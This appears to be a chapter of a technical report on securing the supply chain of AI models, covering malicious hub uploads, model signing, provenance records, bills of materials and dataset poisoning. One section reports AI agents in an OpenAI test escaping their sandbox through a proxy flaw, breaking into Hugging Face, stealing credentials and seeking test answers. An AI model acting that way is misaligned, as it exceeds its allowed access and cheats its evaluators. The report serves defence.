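Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, examined an npm package of this kind in April 2026. Its operator used Hugging Face to host malicious programs and to store stolen data in private datasets. The agent that JFrog caught also used Hugging Face to collect stolen data. A server allowed to both download from and upload to the hub can therefore leak data through a connection that looks routine. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing model-loading servers to download from Hugging Face but not to upload.

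Attackers may also use malicious packages and models in the same campaign. HiddenLayer found that a server behind the fake OpenAI repository had also delivered a program tied to a malicious npm package, and says the two campaigns may be linked.

A version number is weaker protection than a digest. Until July 2026, PyPI let a package's maintainers add files to a release of any age, so a thief with their credentials could have added a malicious file to a version that users had trusted for years. PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days, according to a post by PyPI's Seth Larson that Willison (2026) quotes. Larson knows of no attacker who exploited this. A clinic that had recorded the digests of its package files would have rejected the new file even without PyPI's change.

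### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were part of an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software, and the test environment's only outside connection was a proxy for installing packages. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that proxy, reached the internet and searched Hugging Face for the test's solutions.

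Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents got in with a malicious dataset, which exploited two ways the hub's processing system could run code from uploaded files. As in other attacks of this kind, the code ran on loading, but here the hub itself loaded the data. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal server clusters.

On 16 July Hugging Face wrote that it had found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications it hosts. It made a stronger claim about its own container images and published packages, that they were "verified clean", but did not explain how it had checked them. OpenAI's statement, updated through 29 July, describes the theft of test solutions but does not address whether hosted files changed.

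In a later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain test challenges and solutions, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. Hugging Face based this on about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base and matched them with its own logs.

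This is good evidence because it records what the agents did and fits their apparent goal of cheating on a test. It covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of the encrypted commands. The agents had also reached Hugging Face's source code management system. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorized code change or package that shipped, and no database write from the machines it examined. The article calls these "bounded findings" because they do not show that the agents lacked the access to make such changes.

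If the clinic had recorded the digest of W2 before 9 July, it would not have had to rely on Hugging Face's logs. It could have downloaded the hub's copy again after the intrusion and compared that copy's digest with the recorded one. A new user with no earlier digest could have checked the producer's signature instead, provided the producer kept the signing key outside Hugging Face.

### How rare malicious models are

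Düzgün's scan found five malicious models, or one in about 655,000 repositories. This rate is a poor measure of the clinic's risk for several reasons, one of which is that people do not choose repositories at random.

The scan counted only repositories that were online when it ran. It therefore missed the JFrog repositories, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier, and the fake OpenAI repository, which it had disabled in May. The fake OpenAI repository topped the trending list in less than 18 hours, and a repository that stays online for 18 hours has only about a 0.2% chance of being there at a randomly chosen moment in a year.

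All five models were GGUF files. Many of the 3.27 million repositories contain no GGUF file, so the rate for files like W2 is higher than the overall rate. The tool that Düzgün built and released with the results looks for tampered templates and hidden bytes in GGUF files. Detecting a malicious script beside the weights requires a different scanner, and neither scanner would detect a backdoor like those that Souly and colleagues planted.

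Even for hidden programs, detection depends on where and how a scanner searches. One of the two actors compressed the program in one file, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. The same actor padded the end of the other file so that a scanner reading only the last few kilobytes would miss the program. Düzgün reproduced two further hiding places in the laboratory. The count of five should be treated as a minimum for one kind of attack on one day.

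### Defences against these attacks

The cases differ in whether a trustworthy version ever existed. Pinning a digest ensures that the clinic keeps using the files it first chose, so it protects against later substitution but not against a file that was malicious from the start. Signatures and provenance records help only if the clinic has already decided whose claims to accept, though a rebuild can also expose a false provenance record.

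In the table, each defence covers every file in the download, and the clinic applies it before running anything. Nobody tested these defences during the incidents, so the entries are inferences from how each attack worked.

| Case | Link attacked | Digest pin | Verified signature | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-registered account names, demonstrated in 2025 | Hosting | Yes | Yes, from the original producer | Yes, if the original producer signed it |
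| Malicious npm package, April 2026 | Packages on the server (S) | No | Only with a list of trusted publishers | Only from a trusted signer |
| Fake OpenAI repository, May 2026 | Hosting | No, unless the digest came from OpenAI | Yes, if the user required OpenAI's | Yes, if OpenAI signed it |
| Diffusers timing flaw, published July 2026 | Loading software (S) | Yes, if the pinned version was clean | Yes, unless the attacker had the producer's key | No, if it covered only the weights |
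| Other Diffusers flaws, published July 2026 | Loading software (S) | No, if the code was there from the start | Only with a list of trusted producers | No, if it covered only the weights |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026 | The hub's data processing | No, but it would expose altered files | No, but it would expose altered files | No |
| GGUF files with altered templates or hidden programs, November 2026 | Hosting of converted files (W2) | Only against the later template change | Only with a list of trusted producers | Only from a trusted signer, or with a rebuild |
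| Agent-built models, November 2026 | Hosting | No | Only with a list of trusted producers | Only from a trusted signer |

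## Signing model weights and logging the signatures

The clinic can reject a substituted model even if it never recorded the original's digest, as long as the producer signed the original and the clinic knows whose signature to expect. Programmers have signed software this way for decades. Models need their own signing format mainly because they consist of many files, some of them tens of gigabytes in size.

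The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, supports the main effort to standardize model signing. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a signing tool in April 2025. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the tool's file format as a standard that any hub or company can adopt.

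### From a folder of files to one signature

Suppose the software company wants to sign W1, a folder that holds weights, a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template. If it signed each file separately, someone could combine the new weights with an old tokenizer and every signature would still pass, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. With OMS, the company puts one signature on a list of all the files:

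1. The signing tool computes a digest of every file, usually with SHA-256.
2. It writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its digest.
3. It puts the manifest into canonical form, which fixes the order and layout. Without this step, two programs could write the same list with different spacing and get different digests for it.
4. It signs the manifest with a private key.
5. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in a separate file, such as `model.sig`.

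The manifest uses the in-toto format, a standard for signed statements about software. An envelope holds the manifest and its signature, and an outer layer adds the public key or certificates. Because the signature is stored outside the model files, the same method works for safetensors, GGUF and any later format.

To verify W1, a consumer first checks that it accepts the signer and that the signature on the manifest is valid. It then hashes the files on its own disk and compares each digest with the one in the manifest. Red Hat tested this by signing IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model and then deleting its configuration file. Verification failed even though the weights were intact.

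The check also has to catch added files, because a program placed beside signed weights could run when the model loads. IBM tells Granite users to make sure nobody has added, removed or modified a file. Its verification command skips only `.git` and `.gitattributes`, which Git uses for version control. An attacker could hide an unsigned file in any skipped path, so the list of exceptions should stay short.

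Many producers still sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) says that producers rarely sign the whole release on open hubs, where developers treat templates as code they are free to edit.

### How long hashing takes

A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. A processor core that computes SHA-256 at 1 GB per second needs 140 seconds to hash the weights as a single stream. Adding cores does not shorten this, because SHA-256 needs the result of each 64-byte block before it can process the next.

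If the company divides the weights into 14 shards of 10 GB, 14 cores can hash them in parallel in 10 seconds. The manifest then lists 14 digests instead of one. The producer and the verifier must split the file in the same places, since different shards have different digests. After a change to one shard, the company rehashes only that 10 GB and signs a new manifest.

The 10-second figure holds only if the disk can deliver 14 GB per second. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) measured hashing on a cloud server whose disk was limited to about 0.13 GB per second. The test files were almost entirely random data, which takes as long to hash as real weights.

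| Median time | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hashing during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hashing after the download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added no measurable time, because the processor hashed data faster than it arrived. Hashing afterward added 7% for the smaller file, which fit in the server's 32 GB of memory, and 53% for the larger one, which the server had to read from disk again. Fourteen cores would have saved almost no time for the larger file, since they would all have waited for the same disk.

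A hash computed during the download does not detect later changes on the server. The Coalition for Secure AI advises checking again just before loading, which would take this server about 20 minutes for 140 GB. If the clinic's model has 70 billion parameters, W2 at four bits each is about 35 GB and would take about five minutes. An operator who starts new servers whenever demand rises may be tempted to skip this second check.

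### Company-held keys and keyless signing

NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue with a private key that it keeps itself. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, a user verifies a model by downloading it with its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then running the OpenSSF tool. The user has to trust that NVIDIA has protected the private key and that the certificate came from a reliable source.

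NVIDIA instructs users to get the certificate for checking signatures from the same catalogue service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled the service could therefore replace the model, signature and certificate together, and a first-time user's check would still pass. A user who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice the change.

Sigstore, a set of free signing services, spares a producer from guarding a key for years. Its method is called keyless signing, although it does use a private key, made for one occasion:

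1. An employee or an automated training job logs in with an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a token that confirms the identity.
2. The signing tool creates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity for a short time.
3. The tool signs the manifest and discards the private key.
4. The tool records the signature and certificate in Sigstore's public transparency log and stores proof of the entry with the signature.

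By the time the clinic downloads the model, the certificate has expired. The signature still passes verification because the clinic can use the log entry to confirm that the company signed while the certificate was valid, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains.

Keyless signing spreads the root of trust over more parties. The clinic relies on the identity provider to confirm who logged in, on the certificate authority to check that confirmation, and on the log to keep its entries. It also relies on the keys behind Sigstore. According to *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026), five keyholders signed Sigstore's root of trust in 2021. A producer can reduce the number of outside parties by running the login service itself, as IBM does for Granite, which it signs under an IBM email address.

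Google recommends keyless signing as the default because the average developer would not want to manage keys and replace them after a theft. Company-held keys suit isolated networks better, since keyless verification normally requires access to Sigstore's public services. The two methods also fail differently:

| After a theft | Company-held key | Keyless signing |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief has | The private key | Access to the account or training job that signs |
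| How long the thief can sign | Until consumers stop accepting the key | Until the owner regains control of the account |
| Where the company can see false signatures | Only on files that it happens to find | In the public log |
| What the company must do | Revoke the certificate, distribute a new one and sign its good models again | Secure the account and tell consumers which signatures to reject |

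PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity. In practice, if a rogue insider releases a model in the company's name, the company learns of it afterward, and the model passes verification until consumers learn to reject it. Sigstore nevertheless presents this monitoring as a way to stop such releases.

Google also overstates the benefit when it writes that the log ensures every user gets exactly the same model. A dishonest signer could log two different manifests for one model name and send each to a different group of users, and both would pass verification. Anyone who compared the two log entries could spot the difference, but an ordinary user who verifies one download would not.

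Revocation is difficult under either method. Revoking a keyless certificate has little effect, because the certificate has already expired and its old signatures are meant to remain valid. Consumers instead need a list of bad digests or a rule that rejects everything the account signed between two dates. With a company-held key, consumers have to find out that the company has revoked the certificate, and NVIDIA's published steps do not include a check for this. A user who downloads the certificate each time would receive a replacement key promptly but lose the protection of a saved copy.

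Neither method helps when an attacker controls the system that signs. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. Nesbitt (2026) recounts in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that the project's own release process produced the first malicious releases, which carried valid attestations (signed statements about where a release came from). The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those releases had no attestations, so a user who required attestations would have avoided only the later batch.

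### Signatures along the clinic's chain

The company's signature on W1 does not cover W2, even if the conversion was honest, so the volunteer has to sign W2. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise asks anyone who fine-tunes, distils or otherwise alters a model to sign the result. The volunteer's signed statement should also list W1's digest as the parent of W2, to connect W2 to its origin.

| Link | Signer | What the signed statement should contain | What the clinic still takes on trust |
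|---|---|---|---|
| D | Laboratory | Digests of the stored data files | That the scraped pages were harmless |
| W0 | Laboratory | Digests of the weights, tokenizer and configuration | That training used D and nothing else |
| W1 | Software company | Digests of all files in W1; W0's digest as parent | That W1 came from W0 and the clinical dialogues |
| W2 | Volunteer | Digests of the GGUF file and any files beside it; W1's digest as parent | That the volunteer converted W1 faithfully |
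| S | Nobody | Nothing, since a signature covers files and not a running server | That the cloud provider loaded W2 |

The clinic checks this chain backward. It verifies the volunteer's signature on W2, finds W1's digest in the signed statement, and looks for the software company's signature on that digest. W1 has many files, but the signing tool can hash the list of their digests into a single root digest that identifies the parent. If the company instead supplied an adapter, it would sign the adapter and name the base weights it trained the adapter on.

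A volunteer who plants a backdoor during conversion can still sign the result and name W1 as its parent, as Liu and Tsai note, so a complete set of valid signatures does not show that the volunteer was honest. Only a rebuild of W2 could expose the tampering. If the rebuild does not match W2, the signature ties the false claim to a particular key or account, which other users can then reject.

Linking a model to its parents is not yet routine in OMS. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format, its section for custom annotations was not yet fully supported. The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels of maturity, in order: a signature on a single model, signatures that link a model to its parents, and structured records of how each model was made. A volunteer and a clinic that wanted to use parent digests might have to agree between themselves where to put them.

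### Adoption by late 2026

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in the NGC catalogue, which it describes as the first major hub to offer model signing. A badge on the model's page marks signed versions. The signature identifies the publisher of the copy, who may not be the model's developer. For example, NVIDIA illustrates the badge with Meta's Llama 3.1, but NVIDIA's signature on that copy is not evidence that Meta checked it.

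Kaggle, a Google-owned hub, has tried automatic signing. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. Authors do not have to change how they work. But the hub is the identity provider, so an intruder who could issue its login tokens could sign as any author. Signing at upload also does not protect against changes made between training and upload. OpenSSF calls the work an experiment in one passage but lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS in another, so it is unclear how many Kaggle models are signed.

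On Hugging Face, a producer can place an OMS signature beside the model files. IBM does so for Granite but still labels the feature experimental. Hugging Face's own older system lets users sign commits. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face did not expose users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the website to tell them whether a signature was valid.

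Those counts predate OMS and measure signed commits rather than signed models, so they are a poor guide to 2026. Nobody seems to have published a newer share for Hugging Face, or any figure for how often users verify what they download. Available descriptions suggest that both are low. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that many repositories provide limited cryptographic assurance of a model's origin. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that operators who download models to their servers still had to set up signature checks by hand.

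Examples from ordinary software suggest that making signing and verification the default could raise these numbers. Nesbitt describes an old signing scheme for Ruby packages that is rarely used, according to its own guide. The installer checks those signatures only if the user asks. Debian's installer automatically checks that packages come from Debian. On npm, packages published through an approved automated process have had signed provenance by default since July 2025.

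Model servers could also check signatures automatically. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. The add-on verifies a model before the program that uses it starts, but only if an operator has marked that program for checking. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe, a system for serving models on Kubernetes, run the check when it downloads a model's files.

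The proposed check would block the model on any error, including a missing signature, because an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise bypass the check by deleting the signature file. The same attacker could still keep the service from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. A milder setting would log a warning and start the model anyway. This would help operators prepare for stricter checks but would not stop an attack. The proposal was still under review in July 2026.

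### Lookalike signers, old versions and harmful models

Anyone with a suitable login can get a Sigstore certificate. The impostor behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter could have signed every file in that repository with valid signatures. To verify a signature with the OpenSSF tool, the user therefore supplies the signer's expected identity and identity provider. The clinic should get these directly from the software company, since an impostor would list their own identity on the model page.

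An identity policy can also fail if someone else takes over an identity. npm tied developers' publishing permissions to the name of a code repository instead of its permanent identifier. After a report exposed this, npm began cancelling permissions that developers had not validated within 48 hours. A clinic that accepts a signer by account name alone runs a similar risk if someone else can register the name later.

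Old versions are harder to reject because their signatures are genuine. Suppose the company finds that W1 reveals patient details and publishes a corrected version. An attacker who controls the storage can keep offering the old files with the old signature. A policy that accepts anything the company has signed would accept those files, or a different model from the same company. The clinic can prevent this by pinning the new version's digest or by requiring a specific model name and version in the signed statement.

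These rules work only once the clinic knows that a newer version exists, and an attacker can also hide the announcement. The Update Framework, an older system for distributing software, addresses this with short-lived signed statements of which version is the latest. If no new statement arrives before the last one expires, the user knows something is wrong. Kliukovkin's proposal for KServe does not solve this problem.

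An identity policy cannot protect the clinic when a trusted producer signs a harmful model. Google's case for signing depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy. If an attacker has poisoned D, the laboratory will unknowingly sign a backdoored W0. Signed parent digests make a recall possible, however. If the laboratory later publishes W0's digest as a warning, the clinic can trace W2 back to W0 and withdraw W2, even though the laboratory does not know W2 exists.

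## Signed records of how a model was made

The clinic learns from W0's digest in a signed statement which model W1 came from, but little about how W0 was turned into W1. A provenance record supplies this information by listing the inputs to a model, the process that combined them and the digest of the result. Whoever vouches for the record signs it.

### A record for W1

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos list what a record of training should contain:

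- the identity and digest of every dataset, and how the producer sampled from it
- the training scripts and configuration, with the code commit
- library versions and the digest of the container image, a packaged copy of the software environment
- the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and random seeds
- the type of processor and its driver versions
- start and end times, a checksum of the training logs and the digests of the output files

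A fine-tuned model's record also needs the digest of its parent, which the list does not mention.

The usual container for such a record is an in-toto statement. Its "subject" identifies the artifact, and its "predicate" holds the claims about it. A short statement for W1 could look like this, with invented values, shortened digests and plain names where the real format uses web addresses:

```
{
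  "_type": "in-toto statement, version 1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "W1", "digest": {"sha256": "9c41..."}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "fine-tuning",
      "externalParameters": {
        "learningRate": 0.00002, "batchSize": 64,
        "epochs": 3, "seed": 17
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "W0", "digest": {"sha256": "51d0..."}},
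        {"name": "dialogues", "digest": {"sha256": "e7b2..."}},
        {"name": "training code", "digest": {"gitCommit": "3fa8..."}},
        {"name": "container image", "digest": {"sha256": "08c6..."}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "the company's training service"}
    }
  }
}
```

To use the record, a consumer checks the signature over the whole statement, computes the root digest of the W1 files it holds and looks for that digest under "subject". In-toto's *Statement layer specification* matches subjects purely by digest, regardless of name, so nobody can pass the record off as the history of a different model. A subject may list digests from several hash functions, and a match on any one of them is enough. A consumer should decide in advance which functions it accepts, because otherwise the check is only as strong as the weakest function listed.

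The company may not want to publish its training settings. Tan and his co-authors suggest recording some of them as hashes. Each hash would need to include a random number, as a commitment does, because settings such as learning rates are easy to guess.

The line for the dialogues gives one digest for the whole collection, so it commits to the patients' exact words without revealing them. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends this for sensitive data, along with a description of the preprocessing and sampling. A dataset's name would be much weaker evidence. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (2024), a white paper from Google, notes that people often clean, copy or extend a dataset without giving it a new version number. It recommends storing each transformed version as a separate dataset with its own record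 that links back to the original. The white paper leaves open whether a record should name only the dataset or cover every example in it. Covering every example would let an auditor check whether training used a particular document, but it takes more storage and work.

### The SLSA levels

How much the record is worth depends on who wrote it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades this for ordinary software. It grew out of Google's internal controls, which the company released as SLSA in 2021 and later donated to OpenSSF. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

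| Level | Requirement | What it takes to forge a record |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | There is no record |
| L1 | A record of how the producer built the artifact, possibly incomplete or unsigned | Almost nothing |
| L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | A deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one |
| L3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the user's build steps | A vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit |

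Google (2023) argued that SLSA needs no special extension for models, because training is a build and the training data is a dependency. At the time, its tools offered only experimental support for smaller models. The white paper a year later still defended the analogy but described several ways in which training fits it poorly.

Ordinary software is usually built from a script, and the build finishes quickly. Training a large model can take months, on specialised hardware that is hard to isolate, and often includes improvised steps that no central configuration records. L3 requires a fresh environment for each build, but a long training run may stop and restart many times, each time loading a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished weights. In a shared environment, an attacker who altered a checkpoint would change the model without touching the training code. *Securing the AI Software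 Supply Chain* therefore favours signing every checkpoint on long shared runs, although Google's tool leaves this off by default because checkpoints are huge and signing them causes delays. A laboratory could treat each restart as a separate build with the previous checkpoint as an input, which would give W0 a chain of records.

Training software also lets staff feed new data or code into a running job, because restarting it would cost too much. An L3 service must record any such outside influence as a parameter of the build, so a late addition to D would have to appear in the record for W0.

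SLSA is much weaker on the data a build uses. Even at L3, the list of dependencies, which for a model includes the training data, is "best effort", so an L3 record for W0 could omit part of D and still meet the specification. SLSA's maintainers are considering complete lists and builds without network access for a possible fourth level.

An L3 build may also call an outside computer. If the software company started its fine-tuning from a certified build service but ran the computation on a rented cluster, the service could attest to the request and the returned files, but not to what the cluster did. The clinic would have to notice from the record that the work took place elsewhere.

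The white paper describes three ways to collect the missing information. A producer can add logging to the programs that read data and save models, but some jobs will bypass those programs. The producer can also search low-level storage logs, which cover every file access but are hard to match to particular models. Or it can run each job in a sandbox that blocks any file not on a declared list. The sandbox gives the best evidence, but an organisation has to move all its training into it. Google was exploring the use of storage logs.

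The volunteer's conversion of W1 into W2 fits SLSA better. It is short and scripted and needs no special processors, so an existing build service could run it and sign the record. SLSA grades each build separately, so a high level for W2 would give no assurance about W1 or W0, and the clinic would need a record for every link.

Adoption has been slow. Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, still listed long, costly training as a problem for SLSA. According to an OpenSSF (2026) abstract for an October talk, models remain outside established frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto. That claim is too strong for in-toto, which OpenSSF's own signing format uses. However, the abstract's criticisms of fragmented lineage and unverifiable training environments match the gaps Google described.

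### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a product's components, with their versions and licences, in a machine-readable format, so that a company can find every product containing a flawed library. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models, datasets, training details and known limitations.

The two dominant formats are SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. SPDX's AI and Dataset profiles came out with version 3.0 in April 2024. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) recount in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* how a group with more than 90 participants considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. The group made few of them mandatory because it put adoption ahead of completeness. Organisations tend to choose SPDX for licensing and provenance, and CycloneDX for tracking vulnerabilities.

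Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, tested how much of an AIBOM can be filled in from public information on Hugging Face. They ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the models they found. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.70.

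The scoring is generous because it gives 20 points for basic fields, such as the format version and a serial number, which were present in every file. The part that covers the model card, where a producer describes training, evaluation and limitations, was 19.51% complete on average. Only 38,542 files (39%) listed any dataset, and 24,884 (25%) included hyperparameters, the settings of the training run. Licences were more common, appearing in 73% of files.

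Erfan and colleagues generated the AIBOMs themselves, so these figures measure what producers disclose on their model pages, not how many AIBOMs producers have published. The study checked whether each field had content but did not test its accuracy, so a model that names the wrong dataset scores as well as one that names the right dataset. The clinic could generate an AIBOM for W2 this way in minutes, but it would contain only what the volunteer had typed on the model page, in a tidier format.

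An AIBOM made during training can be stronger evidence. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that records dataset and model hashes while the job runs and signs the result, which brings the AIBOM close to a provenance record. Google's white paper argues that a new kind of bill of materials may be unnecessary, because SLSA provenance can already carry the supply-chain information and model cards usually hold the rest. SLSA treats bills of materials and provenance as complementary, because a bill of materials lists components in detail and a provenance record can show how someone produced that list. For the clinic, the format matters less than whether each entry has a digest and whether the signer could know that the entries were correct.

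### An admission gate

Records protect people only if something checks them before a model runs. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos propose a gate that every artifact must pass before it enters an organisation's training or serving systems. The gate receives the training claims along with release claims about how to use the artifact safely. The release claims cover the file format, any custom code, scan results and the permissions the model needs, such as network access.

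The gate then works through a series of checks:

1. It checks the file format and refuses to load formats that can run code.
2. It verifies signatures and in-toto records if there are any.
3. It scans packages and model files for malicious code.
4. For high-risk artifacts, it can also use reports from security tools that watch the model load in an isolated environment, for example an unexpected network connection.

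The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and records the reasons. Tan and his co-authors give the example of a model from a public hub that has no identified signer and comes in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and reports what is missing to staff. If a trial load in isolation then shows suspicious activity, the gate blocks the model. Even an artifact that passes runs with limited permissions, so a mistake does less damage.

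*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper and reports no results. It proposes testing the gate on known types of attack and measuring delays, false alarms and the work that quarantine creates for staff. It also proposes measuring coverage, defined as the share of attack steps at which at least one of the gate's rules fires. Coverage alone could mislead, because a gate that quarantined every file would score 100%, so the false-alarm rate on harmless models will matter as much. Few models on public hubs carry signed records, so a strict gate might quarantine most of them at first, and staff who face a long queue may start approving files without checking them properly.

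Because scans can miss a backdoor, the gate's authors add that organisations may need tests specific to the model's task.

### What governments require

Most official rules require producers to describe their models, but few require proof that the description is accurate. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation must include the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected and cleaned the data. The provider must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk must publish the summary but are exempt from the other two duties.

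The European Commission's template for the summary covers the names of large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains. The clinic might learn from such a summary that the laboratory had scraped a certain health forum, but not which pages it used or what they contained when they were scraped. Article 53 does not require a dataset digest, a signature or any cryptographic link between the documentation and the weights.

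ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for the security of AI systems, comes closer to requiring evidence. Developers who follow it must document where public training data came from and release cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. Recipients can check the files against the hashes, but the record of the data is only a description. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

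The strongest recommendations on data come from *AI Data Security*, guidance that agencies of the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued in May 2025. It advises organisations to hash and sign their datasets and to track changes in a signed, append-only record. It also encourages buyers to seek formal assurance from model suppliers that their training data contained no known compromised material. None of this is mandatory, and buyers who get that assurance are again relying on the supplier's own statement. Official work on AIBOMs is at an earlier stage. A G7 working group set out a shared vision for AIBOMs in 2025, but it did not oblige anyone to publish one.

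A laboratory could therefore meet its EU duties with an honest document that no outsider can check. A signed provenance record would go beyond those duties, but the clinic would still have to trust the signer.

### False records with valid signatures

The strongest objection to provenance records is that a signer can lie. Suppose someone at the software company adds 100 poisoned examples to the clinical dialogues, the number Boisvert and colleagues needed for a nearly reliable backdoor in their retail tests. The record for W1 still lists the digest of the clean dialogues. The clinic checks the signature, hashes W1 and compares W0's digest with the laboratory's, and everything matches. Each digest identifies one artifact, but the clinic has only the signer's word that the listed inputs produced W1.

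The company or a single employee might be lying, or nobody at the company might know the record is false. In the SolarWinds attack, which SLSA cites, intruders planted a program in the build system that added malicious behaviour to each build. The Ultralytics releases had valid attestations for a similar reason. A signer can also mislead without saying anything false, by leaving a dataset off a list that SLSA does not require to be complete.

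A separate, isolated service can write the record instead. At SLSA's L3, the company's training job cannot reach the signing key, and the service generates or verifies most of the record's contents. An employee who wanted to hide the poisoned examples could no longer edit the record. But the company still supplies the training code, which may fetch more data from the network. The record would correctly identify the code, but someone would have to read the code to find the problem. SLSA also lets the company's own build steps report the output digest.

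Isolation protects against employees and outside intruders much better than against the company that runs the service. SLSA states that it does not address producers who intentionally make malicious software, and that it offers no solution to them when the software is closed-source. An outside build service would help, but the white paper predicts that models will need custom trainers that support specialised processors. Most laboratories with their own clusters would be both producer and build service for a base model such as W0. Research systems such as Atlas, Laminator and AICert use protected hardware to attest to parts of the process, which moves some of the trust to the chip's maker.

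Several signers can make lying harder if each has independent knowledge. A second signature from someone who has only read the company's record adds no evidence that it is true. If two services rebuild W2 from W1 and get the same digest as the volunteer, the record can be false only if all three are dishonest or compromised. SLSA warns that rebuilders who share the same software may share its flaws, so one attacker could compromise them all. A second build of W0 is usually impractical, but different parties could still sign the facts they know. The supplier of the dialogues could sign their digest, which would expose a company that listed an altered set. This would not expose the 100 extra examples if the company listed the supplier's digest correctly and left those examples out of the record.

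Penalties give a signer a reason to be honest. SLSA expects L2 to deter people who could lose their jobs or face legal action. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and one of the grounds is giving regulators incorrect or misleading information. Deterrence still depends on the chance of discovery. If p is the probability that someone exposes the lie, F the penalty and G the gain, a signer who cares only about money is deterred when

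p × F > G.

The probability of detection, p, may be close to zero for a hidden change to private training data. The penalty, F, is small for a volunteer who uses a pseudonym. If a thief signs with a stolen key, the penalty falls on the key's owner.

Independent checks of the training itself could raise p. An auditor could re-run part of the fine-tuning or ask for a cryptographic proof of it, and might find that the listed dialogues do not produce W1. Such a check needs the exact data, code, settings and starting weights, which the record contains. If the record gave only a dataset's name and a vague account of the process, an auditor who got different weights could not tell whether the company had lied or the description was incomplete.

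## Committing to a training dataset

An auditor who wants to re-run part of W1's training needs the exact clinical dialogues, which the software company can supply because it holds them all. The exact contents of the laboratory's dataset D are harder to establish, because many web datasets are lists of addresses rather than copies of pages, and a page can change after someone lists it and before someone else downloads it.

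### Pages that change after collection

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this gap in ten image datasets. Each dataset lists web addresses with a caption or name for every image, and users download the images themselves. Maintainers leave the images out because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. When a web domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who later downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and later users see different content at the same address.

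In 2023, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images, by buying domains for less than $60 a year. $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05%. Another dataset, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had expired by then.

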